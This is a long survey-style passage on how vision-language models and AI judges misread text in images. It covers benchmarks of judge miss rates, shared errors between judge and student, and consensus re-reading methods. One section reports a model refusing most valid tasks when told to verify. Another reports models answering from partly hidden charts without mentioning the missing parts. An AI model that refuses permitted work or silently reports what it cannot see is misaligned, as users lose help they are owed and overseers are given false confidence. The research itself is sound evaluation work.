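A name or a product code, like the last digit of a price, can rarely be guessed from context. Lee and colleagues tested models on 150 real documents containing ten-character product codes. They scored the models by F1, which combines precision and recall and reaches 100% only if a model finds every code and reports no wrong ones. Of five small vision-language models that read the pages directly, Qwen3.5-4B scored 93.8% and the others between 35.3% and 77.6%. When docTR transcribed the pages and Claude Sonnet 4.5 picked out the codes from its text, the score was 96.1%. With Tesseract in place of docTR, it was 86.4%. The comparison favors the conventional OCR systems because they were paired with a much stronger language model. But the low scores show that a model can fail on strings even when it has no likely alternative to substitute.

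Numbers printed on a chart are just as hard to guess from the surrounding text, but the chart also shows their approximate size. If noise or an overlapping object hides a bar's label, a model could estimate the number from the bar's height and report it as though it had read it. Even a close estimate would be invented text. Two models could estimate similar values for the same bar, but they would be less likely to agree on the last digit.

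Lee and colleagues note that altering characters and hiding them test different things. A model that writes "problem" when the image shows "prbolem" overrides visible evidence. If a value is hidden, the image doesn't contain the evidence, and the model should say that the value can't be read instead of supplying one.

### Where conventional OCR does worse

Conventional OCR does well in the tests with altered text, partly because those tests measure what it does best. But on the clean Korean pages, Tesseract got 40.1% of words wrong, compared with 4.0% for olmOCR-2. On the real Arabic scans of Karamolegkou and colleagues, Tesseract's median character error rate was 24.6%, worse than all five vision-language models. Kraken had the lowest rate, 3.1%, but its developers had trained it on similar books. In the Uruguayan archive, docTR's median word error rate was 25.2%, compared with 5.0% for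 Qwen 3.6.

Conventional systems also make errors that vision-language models mostly avoid. Many Arabic letters differ only in their dots, and wrong dots made up 11.2% of Kraken's errors but only 2% to 3% of the vision-language models' errors. Both Kraken and Tesseract misread digits too. But neither repeated itself endlessly or added formatting codes, as some vision-language models did. Neither put Latin letters into Arabic text, which the vision-language models did on 0.1% to 2.7% of lines.

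Gardella and colleagues suggest that conventional OCR and vision-language models may fail in different places. If so, OCR could be a useful check on a vision-language model even where OCR is less accurate, but the researchers haven't confirmed this.

### Which errors a second model would repeat

Two models are most likely to make the same error when they replace the text in the image with the word they expect, because every model that corrects "prbolem" will write "problem". They would probably also correct many of the same words, since corrections are concentrated in short words that still resemble the original. GPT-5.4-mini and Qwen3.5-4B restored the original word in about a quarter of their errors on scrambled words, so one might approve the other's corrections. Gemini-3-Flash never did this, so it would be a better judge of such errors.

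Degraded images tend to make models fail in the same places. All seven systems in the Greek and Arabic study misread the same 946 of 32,892 Arabic words. If the systems had failed independently at their overall error rates, they would have shared at most about 400 errors, even counting every kind of word error. In Greek, all seven misread the same 13 words, while independent failures would predict fewer than one. These counts don't show whether the systems misread each word in the same way.

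That probably depends on how much of the text survives. In the Uruguayan region with nothing left to read, the models invented different words. A half-legible digit has fewer plausible readings. Suppose two models both misread a blurred 8 that could pass only for a 3 or a 6, and each reads it as a 3 with probability *p*. If their errors are independent, they agree with probability *p*² + (1 − *p*)², which is at least one half.

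Image damage also affects some models more than others. Kargaran and colleagues made an artificially aged copy of every image in their benchmark. On Latin script, the share of near-perfect transcriptions fell by 13.8% for GPT-4.1 and 19.7% for olmOCR-2, relative to the clean images. A judge that is less affected by damage than the student could catch some of the student's errors.

With a rare script, both models are likely to fail. They may even fall back on the same familiar script, but they are unlikely to produce exactly the same sentence in it. A judge that fails this way usually has no usable reading, so its labels would be mostly noise. The choice of judge can make a large difference. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite transcribed 98% of the Gujarati sentences almost perfectly, while PaddleOCR-VL-1.5 never answered in the Gujarati script.

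The effect of small text is harder to isolate. *VisualOverload* (Gavrikov, Lin and colleagues, 2025) includes 118 questions about text in crowded paintings, most of them scaled to about 4K resolution. The best of 37 models, OpenAI's o4-mini, answered 62.7% correctly. But the questions also required models to find the right spot and read old lettering in several languages, and typos caused particular trouble.

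The tests with random five-character codes are cleaner evidence. In them, the smallest readable letter varied with the model and the size of the image. A judge that receives the image at the same resolution as the student, through a similar encoder, will probably fail to read the same characters, though one that receives more detail may not. The toy-shop error is most likely of this kind, since a small 8 looks much like a small 6, and a judge with the same view of the tag could easily make the same mistake.

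## How often judges accept wrong text: tests with known errors

To measure how often a judge accepts mistakes, researchers need answers they already know are wrong. They can plant an error by changing a detail in a correct answer, or collect a model's real mistakes and have people label them. In one large test, four recent judges missed from about one in nine to nearly half of the errors planted in written answers about images, depending mostly on how the researchers asked for the grade. Only some of those errors involved text, so the figures are a rough guide to how often judges accept a misreading.

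### Planting errors in correct answers

Khan and colleagues' benchmark, FOCUS, contains 4,089 altered outputs, of which 1,726 are written answers about images and 2,363 are images that a model generated from prompts. For the written answers, the researchers picked 600 questions from seven existing benchmarks. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote correct answers and then altered them. Human annotators checked every alteration and threw out the ones that were too obvious. They classed 1,253 of the rest as errors that deserve a lower score and 473 as harmless changes.

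One question is about a billboard showing a city's commuting statistics. The correct answer uses the printed goal, a 25% increase in active commuting, and concludes that 75,000 people will still travel by other means. The altered answer uses 20% instead and calculates 76,000 from it. As in the toy-shop example, the altered answer is internally consistent, so a judge can find the error only by looking at the image.

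The definition of a miss depends on the grading format. In single-answer scoring, the judge scores the correct and altered answers separately, and a miss means both got the same score. In pairwise comparison, a miss means the judge didn't prefer the correct answer. The researchers ran each comparison in both orders. In reference-guided scoring, the judge had the correct answer as a reference, and a miss means it gave the altered answer full marks.

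The miss rates for written answers were as follows. "Named axes" means that the judge graded qualities such as relevance, trustworthiness and clarity separately.

| Format | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Qwen3.5-397B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single answer, plain prompt | 32.3% | 44.1% | 41.6% | 40.6% |
| Single answer, general rubric | 36.6% | 44.8% | 47.6% | 40.8% |
| Single answer, named axes | 27.8% | 28.2% | 24.6% | 33.3% |
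| Pairwise, plain prompt | 13.1% | 15.7% | 22.8% | 14.3% |
| Pairwise, named axes | 11.6% | 15.7% | 14.5% | 13.7% |
| Reference-guided | 15.1% | 18.7% | 19.9% | 21.8% |

The format matters more than the choice of judge. A general rubric, which describes what a poor or excellent answer looks like, made every judge slightly or clearly worse. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best in most rows, but it also wrote both versions of every answer, so its lead may not hold for answers written by other models.

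Pairwise comparison did well even though its plain prompt had no instruction to check the image. This is probably because the two answers differed only in the planted error, so the judge could see which detail to check. Two answers that a student writes during training usually differ in many ways, and if both contain the same misreading, comparing them doesn't reveal it.

Pairwise judges can also be right by luck. If Gemini guessed whenever it had no usable reading of the disputed detail, it would be right about half the time, so its miss rate of 13.1% could mean that it guessed in as many as 26.2% of cases. In single-answer scoring, a judge that overlooks the detail would tend to give both versions the same score, which always counts as a miss. The gap between 32.3% and 13.1% may therefore overstate how much more carefully the judge looks when it has two answers. Guessing probably accounts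 for less than this calculation allows, because judges could also declare a tie, which counts as a miss.

### How many of the errors are misread text

Three of the benchmark's error types cover most of the misread text: numerical errors (86), misreadings of charts, tables and labels (62), and contradictions of visible facts, such as reporting a STOP sign as GO (60). Together they make up about 17% of the 1,253 errors. Khan and colleagues don't give separate miss rates for these types, so the totals above combine misread text with wrong colors, invented objects and misplaced furniture.

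Even these three types include errors that have nothing to do with reading characters. Counting five dogs instead of three is a numerical error. In one of the chart and table examples, a departure board lists the 10:45 train as canceled, and the altered answer says it is 45 minutes late. Both statuses are on the board, but the answer gives the train the wrong one.

The three types belong to a larger group of reasoning errors. In single-answer scoring, judges had more trouble with two other groups, which cover visible objects and the meaning of a scene. Judges may therefore catch misread text somewhat more often than the totals suggest, but this evidence is weak because the reasoning group also includes reordered steps and invented causes.

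The generated images test the judge's reading more directly, since the error is in the picture. The researchers changed "RESERVED" on a parking space to "RESERVEB" and "Breathe" on a foggy window to "Braethe". A judge that reads what it expects to see will miss both, like a model that turns "prbolem" into "problem". Across all kinds of image error, single-answer judges with the plain prompt missed 46.2% to 54.8% of the errors. Errors in rendered text were particularly hard for judges that had a correct image for reference. There is no separate figure for misspellings, and the text group also includes signs with missing boards and mislabeled diagrams.

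### Judges also react to harmless changes

A judge can achieve a low miss rate in single-answer scoring simply by changing its scores a lot. The 473 harmless changes provide a check on this, because a good judge should leave the score alone. The table shows how often each judge's score changed:

| Judge and prompt | After a real error | After a harmless change |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, plain | 67.7% | 56.6% |
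| GPT-5.4, plain | 55.9% | 52.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, plain | 58.4% | 56.9% |
| Qwen3.5-397B, plain | 59.4% | 50.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, named axes | 72.2% | 64.0% |
| GPT-5.4, named axes | 71.8% | 71.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, named axes | 75.4% | 73.7% |
| Qwen3.5-397B, named axes | 66.7% | 57.5% |

GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 changed their scores almost as often for harmless changes as for real errors. Named axes raised both rates. Part of the apparent improvement in detection may be mechanical, because an error counts as missed only if the scores on all the relevant axes stay the same. A judge that gives more scores therefore has more chances to change one.

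The judges may still have noticed more than a few of the errors, because these figures count any change in score, and real errors may have lowered scores more consistently than harmless changes did. Some of the "harmless" changes may also have made an answer slightly worse, since they came from the same process that was meant to produce errors. But a miss rate of 42% doesn't show that the judge found the other 58%.

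Pairwise judges have a similar weakness. They were allowed to declare a tie, but when both answers were equally good, they did so in only about 12% to 23% of cases. In training, each unnecessary preference would produce a pair whose rejected answer is as good as the preferred one. If the judge favors a certain style in these cases, the student learns that style.

### Errors that better eyesight wouldn't fix

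Reference-guided scoring gives the clearest evidence that some misses have nothing to do with reading the image. The judge is given the correct answer, which differs from the altered answer only in the planted error, so it could find the error by comparing the two texts. The four judges still gave full marks to between 15.1% and 21.8% of the altered answers. Rewording the reference made the comparison harder, and the miss rate rose from 15.1% to 18.8% for Gemini and from 21.8% to 23.1% for Qwen.

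To see how often a judge noticed an error without lowering the score, Khan and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash search the Gemini judge's written justifications for any mention of a mistake. Counting those mentions as detections improved the results only slightly, though more in single-answer scoring than in pairwise comparison. Even this small improvement may be overstated, because the search counted any mistake, not just the planted one. So in most of the misses, the judge apparently either didn't check the detail or misread it.

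More reasoning doesn't reliably help. The results above come from each model's highest reasoning setting. When the researchers reran the tests of written answers at lower settings, more reasoning improved single-answer scoring but generally made pairwise comparison worse. They couldn't see the models' reasoning, so they could only speculate about why.

### Real mistakes in transcribed documents

Errors that a model makes on its own may be harder to catch than planted ones. *DOCR-Inspector* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested judges on the output of six systems that convert document images into structured text. Its benchmark has 882 cases, each pairing a cropped piece of a page with a system's transcription of it. Three trained annotators reviewed the faulty cases and labeled the errors. Of the 448 cases with ordinary text, 409 contain at least one error.

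The judge gets the image, the transcription and definitions of 28 error types, and has to list the types that occur. The text types include confused characters (such as O and 0), lost characters, missing passages, repetition, extra text that isn't in the image, and formatting problems, such as a heading transcribed as ordinary text. Recall is the share of the labeled error types that the judge named. The last column gives the judge's F1 score for separating good transcriptions from bad ones.

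| Judge | Recall of text error types | F1 for good or bad text |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 12.3% | 46.2% |
| GPT-4o | 31.7% | 72.1% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 42.0% | 83.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 47.2% | 88.5% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B after special training | 81.1% | 96.4% |

Low recall doesn't mean that the judge noticed nothing, because a judge that calls a lost character a punctuation error gets no credit. For training a student, it matters more whether the judge marks a bad transcription as bad. The F1 scores allow a rough estimate, provided that they treat bad transcriptions as the class to be found. In that case,

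recall = (F1 × precision) / (2 × precision − F1)

About 91% of the text cases are bad, so even a judge that flags cases at random has a precision of about 0.91. If GPT-4o's precision was 0.95, then

recall = (0.7205 × 0.95) / (1.90 − 0.7205) ≈ 0.58

By this estimate, GPT-4o accepted about 42% of the bad transcriptions, compared with about 70% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, 17% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 2% for the specially trained model. GPT-4o's figure is similar to the single-answer miss rates in FOCUS, although the two tests used different models and errors.

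The high scores at the other end of the table are less impressive than they look, because so many of the cases are bad. A judge that flagged every case would have an F1 of about 95%, higher than Gemini 2.5 Pro's. Gemini also named many errors that weren't there, and its precision for text error types was only 28.2%.

### Better eyesight or better checking?

The specially trained judge, DOCR-Inspector-7B, is a further-trained version of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the model that did worst in the test. Zhang and colleagues trained it on 212,424 transcriptions, about 81% of which contained errors. They made some errors with simple rules, such as deleting characters, had Gemini 2.5 Flash write others, and took some from real failures.

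The increase in recall from 12.3% to 81.1% suggests, but doesn't prove, that the original model could detect more errors than its verdicts showed. The first stage of training adjusted the vision encoder as well as the language model, so the trained model may read text more accurately. It may also have learned how the researchers name errors, which would raise recall even if it detected nothing new.

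A comparison between versions of the judge helps to separate these explanations. Across text, tables and equations, recall of error types was:

- 18.7% before training
- 52.6% after training to give a verdict without reasoning
- 58.9% after training to reason freely first
- 71.8% after training to work through a checklist of possible errors
- 74.7% after a further round of training with GRPO

The three middle versions learned from the same cases, so the 19-point difference between a direct verdict and the checklist comes mostly from how the judge checks rather than from the images it was trained on. The last stage added about three points even though the vision encoder was frozen. The first jump, from 18.7% to 52.6%, could come from better reading, better checking or familiarity with the error names.

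Training on so many errors made the judge oversensitive, and after the first stage it called good transcriptions bad. Zhang and colleagues addressed this in the GRPO stage with rewards that favored finding all the errors in bad transcriptions and penalized false alarms on good ones.

They also tested whether the judge's findings could help another model repair transcriptions. Qwen2.5-VL-72B corrected the output of two systems, with or without help from the judge. For MonkeyOCR-3B-Pro, the system that was already better at text, unaided correction made the transcriptions worse, raising the average edit distance from 9.8 to 10.5. The distance was 9.9 when Qwen was told which transcriptions were bad, and 7.85 when it was given a list of the specific errors. Describing the errors is much more useful than only saying that a transcription is bad, and a single score in reinforcement learning is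 closer to the latter.

### Telling a model to look for the error

Tests in which models answer questions rather than grade answers give stronger evidence that models often fail to check text they can read. *Beyond Blind Compliance* (Zhou, Wu and Chang, 2026) tests models on 1,600 tasks, each with a flaw that should stop them from answering. In 200, the user states a false value for something in the image, such as the total on a receipt, and asks for a calculation based on it. A careful model would point out that the receipt has a different total.

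The researchers ran each task twice, once with no special instruction and once with an instruction to verify first that the task could be completed. They also included 200 valid tasks to see how often models refused them. The first three columns below are for the false values, and the last is for the valid tasks:

| Model | Objects without being told to verify | Objects when told | Objects for the right reason when told | Refuses a valid task when told |
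|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 3.0% | 97.0% | 90.5% | 9.5% |
| GPT-4o | 9.0% | 96.0% | 83.0% | 15.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 77.0% | 97.5% | 92.5% | 11.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 15.0% | 74.0% | 12.5% | 79.5% |

GPT-5 almost always accepted the false value without the instruction, but when given the instruction with the same images, it correctly explained what was wrong in nine cases out of ten. An inability to read the images therefore can't have been the main problem. The exact percentages are less certain because GPT-4o graded the responses. In a sample of 286, GPT-4o counted 136 as objections, while people counted 101.

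Under a strict instruction, Gemini 3.1 Pro objected to most of the false values, but seldom for the right reason. Across all eight kinds of flaw, it rejected 61.5% of the flawed tasks and 79.5% of the valid ones. A judge that rejected answers at these rates would approve wrong answers more often than correct ones, which is the condition under which training makes a model worse. With a milder instruction to verify only if needed, Gemini rejected 81.3% of the flawed tasks and 19.5% of the valid ones. For GPT-4o, the milder instruction reduced wrong refusals from 15.5% to 2.5%, but it also reduced correct refusals from 81.3% to 61.3%.

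These results probably make checking look easier than it is for a judge. In these tests, the false value is in the request, and the model has few other claims to check. A student's answer may contain dozens of claims, and the judge usually also has to assess its helpfulness and clarity. The plain single-answer prompt in FOCUS lists correctness with respect to the image as only one of six considerations, and judges still missed a third or more of the errors.

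In *Losing the Plot*, Shin, Sampson and colleagues (2025) tested only whether models could find an error. They wrote 100 multiple-choice questions in the style of a Korean school exam, each with a chart and several statements about it, one of them false. On clean charts, GPT-4o found the false statement 70 times, Claude Sonnet 4 76 times and Gemini 2.5 Pro 88 times. On easier charts from real first- and second-year high school exams, all three scored between 97 and 100.

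Even when models were told there was an error and had only a few statements to check, they failed to identify it in 12% to 30% of cases. Not all of these failures involve misread numbers, because many of the questions require comparisons or reasoning about trends. The three models are also older than the judges in FOCUS.

Blur made the models less accurate but not much more cautious. Under heavy Gaussian blur, GPT-4o's score fell to 45 and the other two fell to 54. GPT-4o questioned the image quality or asked for clarification in 16 cases, and the others did so in 11 each. With noise or heavy compression, the models almost never did either. When Shin and colleagues covered the most important parts of a chart, up to 7% of its area, scores fell by 10 to 12 points, and the models often answered from what was left without mentioning that anything was missing. A judge that behaves this way often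 gives no warning when it can't read the text it is checking.

### Why planted errors may understate the problem

In a planted-error test, someone other than the judge chooses the wrong string, so the test leaves out the most harmful case for training, in which the judge misreads the text the same way the student does. Suppose a researcher changes the toy-shop price in the answer from 28.88 to 28.36. A judge that misreads the tag as 28.86 will reject the altered answer because 28.36 doesn't match its reading. The test records a success, even though the same judge would approve a student's answer of 28.86.

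The earlier example with 1,000 fields shows how large the difference can be. In it, the judge misreads 20 fields and shares 12 of those misreadings with the student. Suppose a researcher plants one error in each field and the judge carefully compares every field with its own reading. It rejects the planted error in the 980 fields it reads correctly. In the other 20, it approves the error only if the planted string matches its misreading. Its miss rate on planted errors is therefore at most 2%, compared with 60% on the student's real errors.

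Planted errors also tend to involve text that is easy to read. Gemini 3.1 Pro had to read the original detail to write a correct answer before altering it, and the human reviewers had to be able to confirm the detail. Students' misreadings are more likely to involve small or damaged characters, where the judge is also more likely to fail.

The overall miss rate in FOCUS could be too high for ordinary mistakes, though it could still be too low for the misreadings that judge and student share. The researchers kept only subtle errors, while students also make obvious ones. In addition, 131 of the 1,253 errors leave out a detail or describe it too vaguely, and a judge might reasonably not lower the score for those.

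Li, Wei and colleagues (2024) built most of *VL-RewardBench*, an older benchmark of 1,250 answer pairs, from cases that four small judges had all misjudged. GPT-4o picked the better answer 65.4% of the time. Qwen2-VL-72B did so only 39.5% of the time, which is worse than guessing, even though the four judges included only a smaller version of it. The benchmark doesn't isolate text, because it groups mistakes about text with mistakes about positions, scenes and faces.

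None of these tests covers agents that operate software, whose work a judge may have to grade from screenshots. If an agent types 28.86 into a form instead of the 28.88 given in its instructions, the final screen can look like a completed task. To catch the error, the judge would have to read a small field and compare it with the instructions. The miss rates for photographs and documents may not apply here.

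A more direct test would collect a student's own misreadings of images with known text and give those answers to the judge. Zhang and colleagues' benchmark comes close because it includes transcriptions by GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which also served as judges. But the published scores pool the output of all six systems, so they don't show whether either model was more likely to accept its own errors. They also can't show whether a judge that missed an error had misread the text in the same way. Testing that would require asking the judge to transcribe the text instead of scoring the answer.

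## Reading the image again and comparing the results

A vision-language model can check a transcript by looking at it alongside the image and giving a score, as judges usually do. It can also transcribe the image itself, without seeing the transcript, and a program can then measure how much the two texts differ. Re-reading takes longer because the model has to write out a whole page instead of a number, but it requires the model to read the text in the image.

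If a judge re-reads the toy-shop tag as 28.88, the program finds one wrong character in the student's 28.86, and the error counts against the answer. The judge can no longer ignore the tag or give full marks despite noticing the error. But if the judge also reads 28.86, the program finds no difference.

### One model used both ways

*Consensus Entropy* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2025) compared the two methods on 1,000 PDF pages from textbooks, e-books, academic papers and study materials, mostly in Chinese and English. Qwen2.5-VL-72B had transcribed every page, and a single annotator then graded each transcript against its page (Zhang, 2025, *OCR-Quality*).

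Three models served as checkers. When judging, they saw the page and the transcript and answered with a number from 0 to 1 and nothing else. When re-reading, they transcribed the page, and the researchers converted the difference between the two texts into a grade. The table shows the F1 score for each grade:

| Human grade | Pages | GPT-4o judging | GPT-4o re-reading | Qwen2-VL-7B judging | Qwen2-VL-7B re-reading | Qwen2-VL-72B judging | Qwen2-VL-72B re-reading |
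|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near-perfect | 507 | 72.1 | 57.3 | 70.1 | 70.9 | 72.3 | 66.1 |
| Minor errors | 305 | 18.4 | 40.2 | 19.8 | 39.6 | 23.0 | 40.1 |
| Partly correct | 84 | 21.5 | 38.7 | 0.0 | 27.3 | 11.4 | 28.5 |
| Mostly wrong | 104 | 48.2 | 65.4 | 54.7 | 67.4 | 52.8 | 69.6 |
| Overall | 1,000 | 40.0 | 48.0 | 36.1 | 51.3 | 39.8 | 51.0 |

Re-reading did better overall with every model. The paper advertises a 42.1% improvement, but that is the relative gain for Qwen2-VL-7B alone. The gain was 28.1% for Qwen2-VL-72B and 20.0% for GPT-4o. (GPT-4o's four re-reading scores actually average 50.4, not the printed 48.0, which would make its gain about 26%.)

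GPT-4o and Qwen2-VL-72B identified near-perfect transcripts better by judging them than by re-reading the image. But a high score is easy to get on this grade, because 507 of the 1,000 pages had near-perfect transcripts. A checker that called every transcript near-perfect would get an F1 of about 67, and the two models scored only 3 to 5 points higher when judging. Together with their low scores on the middle grades, this suggests that they gave top marks to many transcripts with errors.

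The overall score also gives the 84 partly correct pages as much weight as the 507 near-perfect ones. If each grade counted in proportion to its number of pages, the scores for judging and re-reading would be about 49 and 51 for GPT-4o, 50 and 55 for Qwen2-VL-72B, and 47 and 57 for Qwen2-VL-7B. Re-reading would still score higher, but the difference for GPT-4o would be small.

The paper also reports AUC, the probability that a checker ranks a randomly chosen good output above a randomly chosen bad one. AUC doesn't depend on where the boundaries between grades lie, and guessing scores 0.5. On outputs from Qwen2.5-VL-72B, re-reading scored 0.92 and judging scored 0.77 to 0.80. Re-reading scored about the same with other Qwen models (0.918) as with InternVL and GPT-4o (0.923).

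The comparison may be somewhat unfair to judging. The judges had to give only a number, whereas DOCR-Inspector-7B, the model specially trained to judge transcripts, found far more errors when it worked through a checklist first. All three checkers also date from 2024.

### Measuring the disagreement

With more than two readings, the simplest measure is the average distance between them. Suppose three models read the price tag as 28.88, 28.88 and 28.86. Dividing each edit distance by the length of the price, five characters, gives 0 for the matching pair and 0.2 for each of the other two pairs, an average of 0.13. A program would pick 28.88 because each reading of 28.88 is on average 0.1 away from the others, while the reading of 28.86 is 0.2 away.

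If two of the models had read 28.86 instead, the average would still be 0.13, but the program would pick the wrong price.

Zhang and colleagues' system combines the readings when they are close, giving more weight to those nearest the rest. If the readings are far apart, it sends the image to a stronger model.

Their formula for disagreement uses entropy, a measure of how evenly a set of shares is spread. In the paper's worked example, the similarities *s* between one reading and all the readings, itself included, become shares that add up to 1:

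*p*ⱼ = *s*ⱼ / (sum of all *s*)

entropy = −Σ *p*ⱼ ln *p*ⱼ

Low entropy is supposed to mean agreement. On the price tag, the formula gives the opposite:

| Three readings | Similarities to the first | Shares | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 28.88 | 1, 1, 1 | 0.333, 0.333, 0.333 | 1.099 |
| 28.88, 28.88, 28.86 | 1, 1, 0.8 | 0.357, 0.357, 0.286 | 1.093 |
| Nothing in common | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 | 0 |

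Identical readings produce equal shares, which give the highest entropy. In the paper's example, three readings of the word "Invoice" have an entropy of about 1.096 when one differs slightly, but three identical readings would have a higher entropy, 1.099.

The reported results probably come from a different calculation. In the paper's sample cases, a well-transcribed page scores 0.99 and a badly transcribed one 0.02, as they would with an ordinary similarity score.

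Any such measure also counts differences in wording as disagreement. When asked a question about a receipt, other models answered "11.90", while GPT-4o gave the same amount in a full sentence. After Zhang and colleagues removed the extra words, GPT-4o's accuracy on the answers with the least disagreement rose from 84.4% to 93.0%.

### Do wrong readings diverge?

The method assumes that correct readings are alike and wrong ones differ. Zhang and colleagues tested this with 210 models on OCRBench, a benchmark of questions about text in images. For most models, accuracy rose as disagreement with a reference model fell. They also tried all 2,024 groups of three models from a set of 24. Combining a group's readings gave better results than its best member alone for 66% of these groups, and for 91% of groups of five. The method did less well on another benchmark, CC-OCR, where two of three groups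 scored below their best member.

*When VLMs Trust Context* (Cheng, Wu and Chang, 2026) presents a harder test, in which one particular wrong reading is likely. Its benchmark, SceneFaith, has 781 generated images of signs, labels, boards and products. Each contains a misspelled word in a scene that suggests the normal spelling, such as "ieopard" where the scene suggests "leopard". A red box marks the word, and the prompt asks for only the text inside the box. The researchers also checked that the misspelling was readable in a crop that left out the scene.

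All 15 models sometimes gave the normal spelling instead of the printed one. The rate ranged from 8.5% for a Gemini 3.1 model to 58.5% for InternVL3-38B and averaged 26.4%. These rates don't apply to ordinary signs, since the researchers designed every image so that the printed spelling differed from the normal one.

The scene contributed to the errors, along with the models' expectations from language. When Cheng and colleagues painted everything outside the red box gray, leaving the word's pixels unchanged, GPT-5.2's rewriting rate fell from 29.6% to 11.0% and Claude Sonnet 4.6's from 12.2% to 2.6%.

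In a separate test, identical patches of text appeared in two kinds of scene. Eleven models rewrote 11.2% of the words on average when the scene supported the normal spelling and 6.9% when it presented the text as an identifier. Removing the scene didn't always reduce the rewriting. The non-reasoning version of the largest Qwen3-VL model rewrote 36.7% of these words against a gray background, more than in either scene.

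Moderate blur raised the average rewriting rate on the main benchmark to 37.0%. Reasoning made two of the three sizes of Qwen3-VL worse. The 8-billion-parameter reasoning version rewrote 37.9% of the words, compared with 19.5% for the ordinary version. In one case, its reasoning included the printed string "uher", but it answered "usher".

### A panel that agrees on the wrong word

Cheng and colleagues then accepted a reading only if GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash all gave exactly the same text. They repeated this with a fourth model, the 32-billion-parameter reasoning version of Qwen3-VL:

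| Rule | Accepted | Correct | Wrong | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three models agree | 474 | 456 | 18 | 3.80% |
| Four models agree | 309 | 291 | 18 | 5.83% |

The three-model panel was more reliable than any of its members, but it left 307 of the 781 images undecided. Across all 781, GPT-5.2 was wrong 32.7% of the time, Claude 15.0% and Gemini 11.7%. Gemini got about 91 images wrong, and on 73 of them at least one other model gave a different answer, even though the images were designed to produce the same error.

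In 16 of the 18 errors that the comparison missed, all three models had written the normal spelling. If each model had rewritten words independently at its overall rate, all three would have done so on only about 3 of the 781 images.

The fourth model made the panel worse. It repeated all 18 errors and disagreed with 165 correct readings, leaving the same number of errors in a smaller set of agreed readings. It repeated all 16 of the rewritten words, compared with the 7 or so that might be expected from its rewriting 44.4% of all words, so most models probably rewrite these words. An extra model helps only if it breaks a larger share of the false agreements than of the correct ones.

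This is compatible with the results on full pages because the two tests involve different errors. A transcript of a page can lose a paragraph, scramble a table or garble a formula in many ways. Two models rarely make exactly the same errors across a whole page, so the distance between their transcripts is a good guide to overall quality. But if both write "leopard" for "ieopard", the distance doesn't change, and that one word is all that SceneFaith tests.

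*When Does Consensus Mean Correctness?* (Khanbayov and Kurban, 2026) states the condition mathematically. Suppose a model reads many versions of an image and gives the right answer with probability *P* and the most common wrong answer with probability *β*. If *β* is greater than *P*, then over enough readings the most common answer is wrong, and the share of readings that agree on it is *β*.

If a model reads a price correctly 30% of the time and its errors are spread evenly over seven wrong prices, each wrong price appears in 10% of readings, and the correct price is the most common reading with only 30% agreement. If every error is 28.86, that wrong price is the most common reading, with 70% agreement. High agreement is therefore misleading only when a single wrong answer dominates. The same reasoning applies to a panel of models.

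Different recognizers also make some of the same errors on real archive text. *Combining Synthetic and Real Data for Low-Resource Historical OCR* (2026) compares three recognizers for Manchu, which made 28, 32 and 34 errors on the same test set. Of the 73 images in the error analysis, all three gave the same wrong transcription for six and disagreed on the other 67. Those six are about a fifth of the most accurate recognizer's 28 errors.

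Under the earlier probability model, making a judge re-read text it would otherwise ignore improves training only if the judge reads the text correctly more often than it makes the same mistake as the student. If the judge makes the same mistake more often, re-reading makes training worse.

### Asking the same model again

A developer with only one model can have it read several versions of an image. Khanbayov and Kurban drew each chart in eight styles, changing features such as the colors, fonts and plotting software but not the data, and asked three small open models the same question about each version. Taking each model's most common answer raised accuracy by 5.5 to 6.1 percentage points over a single reading. Asking eight times about one unchanged image changed accuracy by −0.8 to +1.3 points.

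However, agreement did not work well as a training target. When the researchers trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on its own most common answers, its accuracy fell in all five runs on two kinds of chart left out of training.

A misreading that survives every redrawing looks like a reliable answer. In a companion paper, Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *Consistency Has a Computable Blind Spot*, work out which misreadings survive a given set of alterations. They use the following definitions:

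- A misreading is a function *e* that turns the true answer *a* into the reported answer *e*(*a*). It is systematic if *e* stays the same whatever the style of the chart.
- An edit changes the chart's data so that the correct answer changes from *a* to *φ*(*a*), where *φ* is known in advance.

A model that reads correctly should change its answer by *φ* as well. The test compares the model's answer on the edited chart, *e*(*φ*(*a*)), with its original answer with the known change applied, *φ*(*e*(*a*)). This comparison doesn't require the true answer.

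Suppose the true value is 40:

| Misreading | Original answer | Value tripled to 120 | Value raised by 10 to 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubles every value | 80 | answers 240, test expects 240 | answers 100, test expects 90 |
| Adds 5 to every value | 45 | answers 125, test expects 135 | answers 55, test expects 55 |

A model that doubles every value it reads passes the check when the researchers triple the value, because doubling and tripling commute, meaning they give the same result in either order. The main theorem is that a set of edits misses exactly those systematic misreadings that commute with every edit in the set. Adding an edit can shrink the set of missed misreadings but never enlarge it.

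Two separate tests, one that triples a chart's values and one that adds 10 to them, together expose every misreading that multiplies by a constant, adds a constant or does both. Redrawing the chart in a new style exposes none of these misreadings, because that test only checks whether the answer stays the same, and a systematic misreading gives the same wrong answer both times.

Mixed-up labels are harder to catch. If a model always confuses the labels A and B, swapping A and B on the chart won't reveal it. When there are at least five labels, shifting every label by one position leaves fewer undetectable mix-ups than a swap does. On 150 charts with six labels, shifting flagged 66 charts, compared with 8 for a swap.

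Khanbayov and Kurban say that this eightfold difference matches their theory, but the theory's ratio compares how many possible rearrangements each method misses. Of the 720 ways to rearrange six labels, a swap misses 48 and a rotation misses 6. If all rearrangements were equally likely, the swap would catch 93% of the errors and the rotation 99%. Evidently, either real mix-ups are concentrated among those that a swap misses, or the models don't make them consistently.

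### Errors that no alteration exposed

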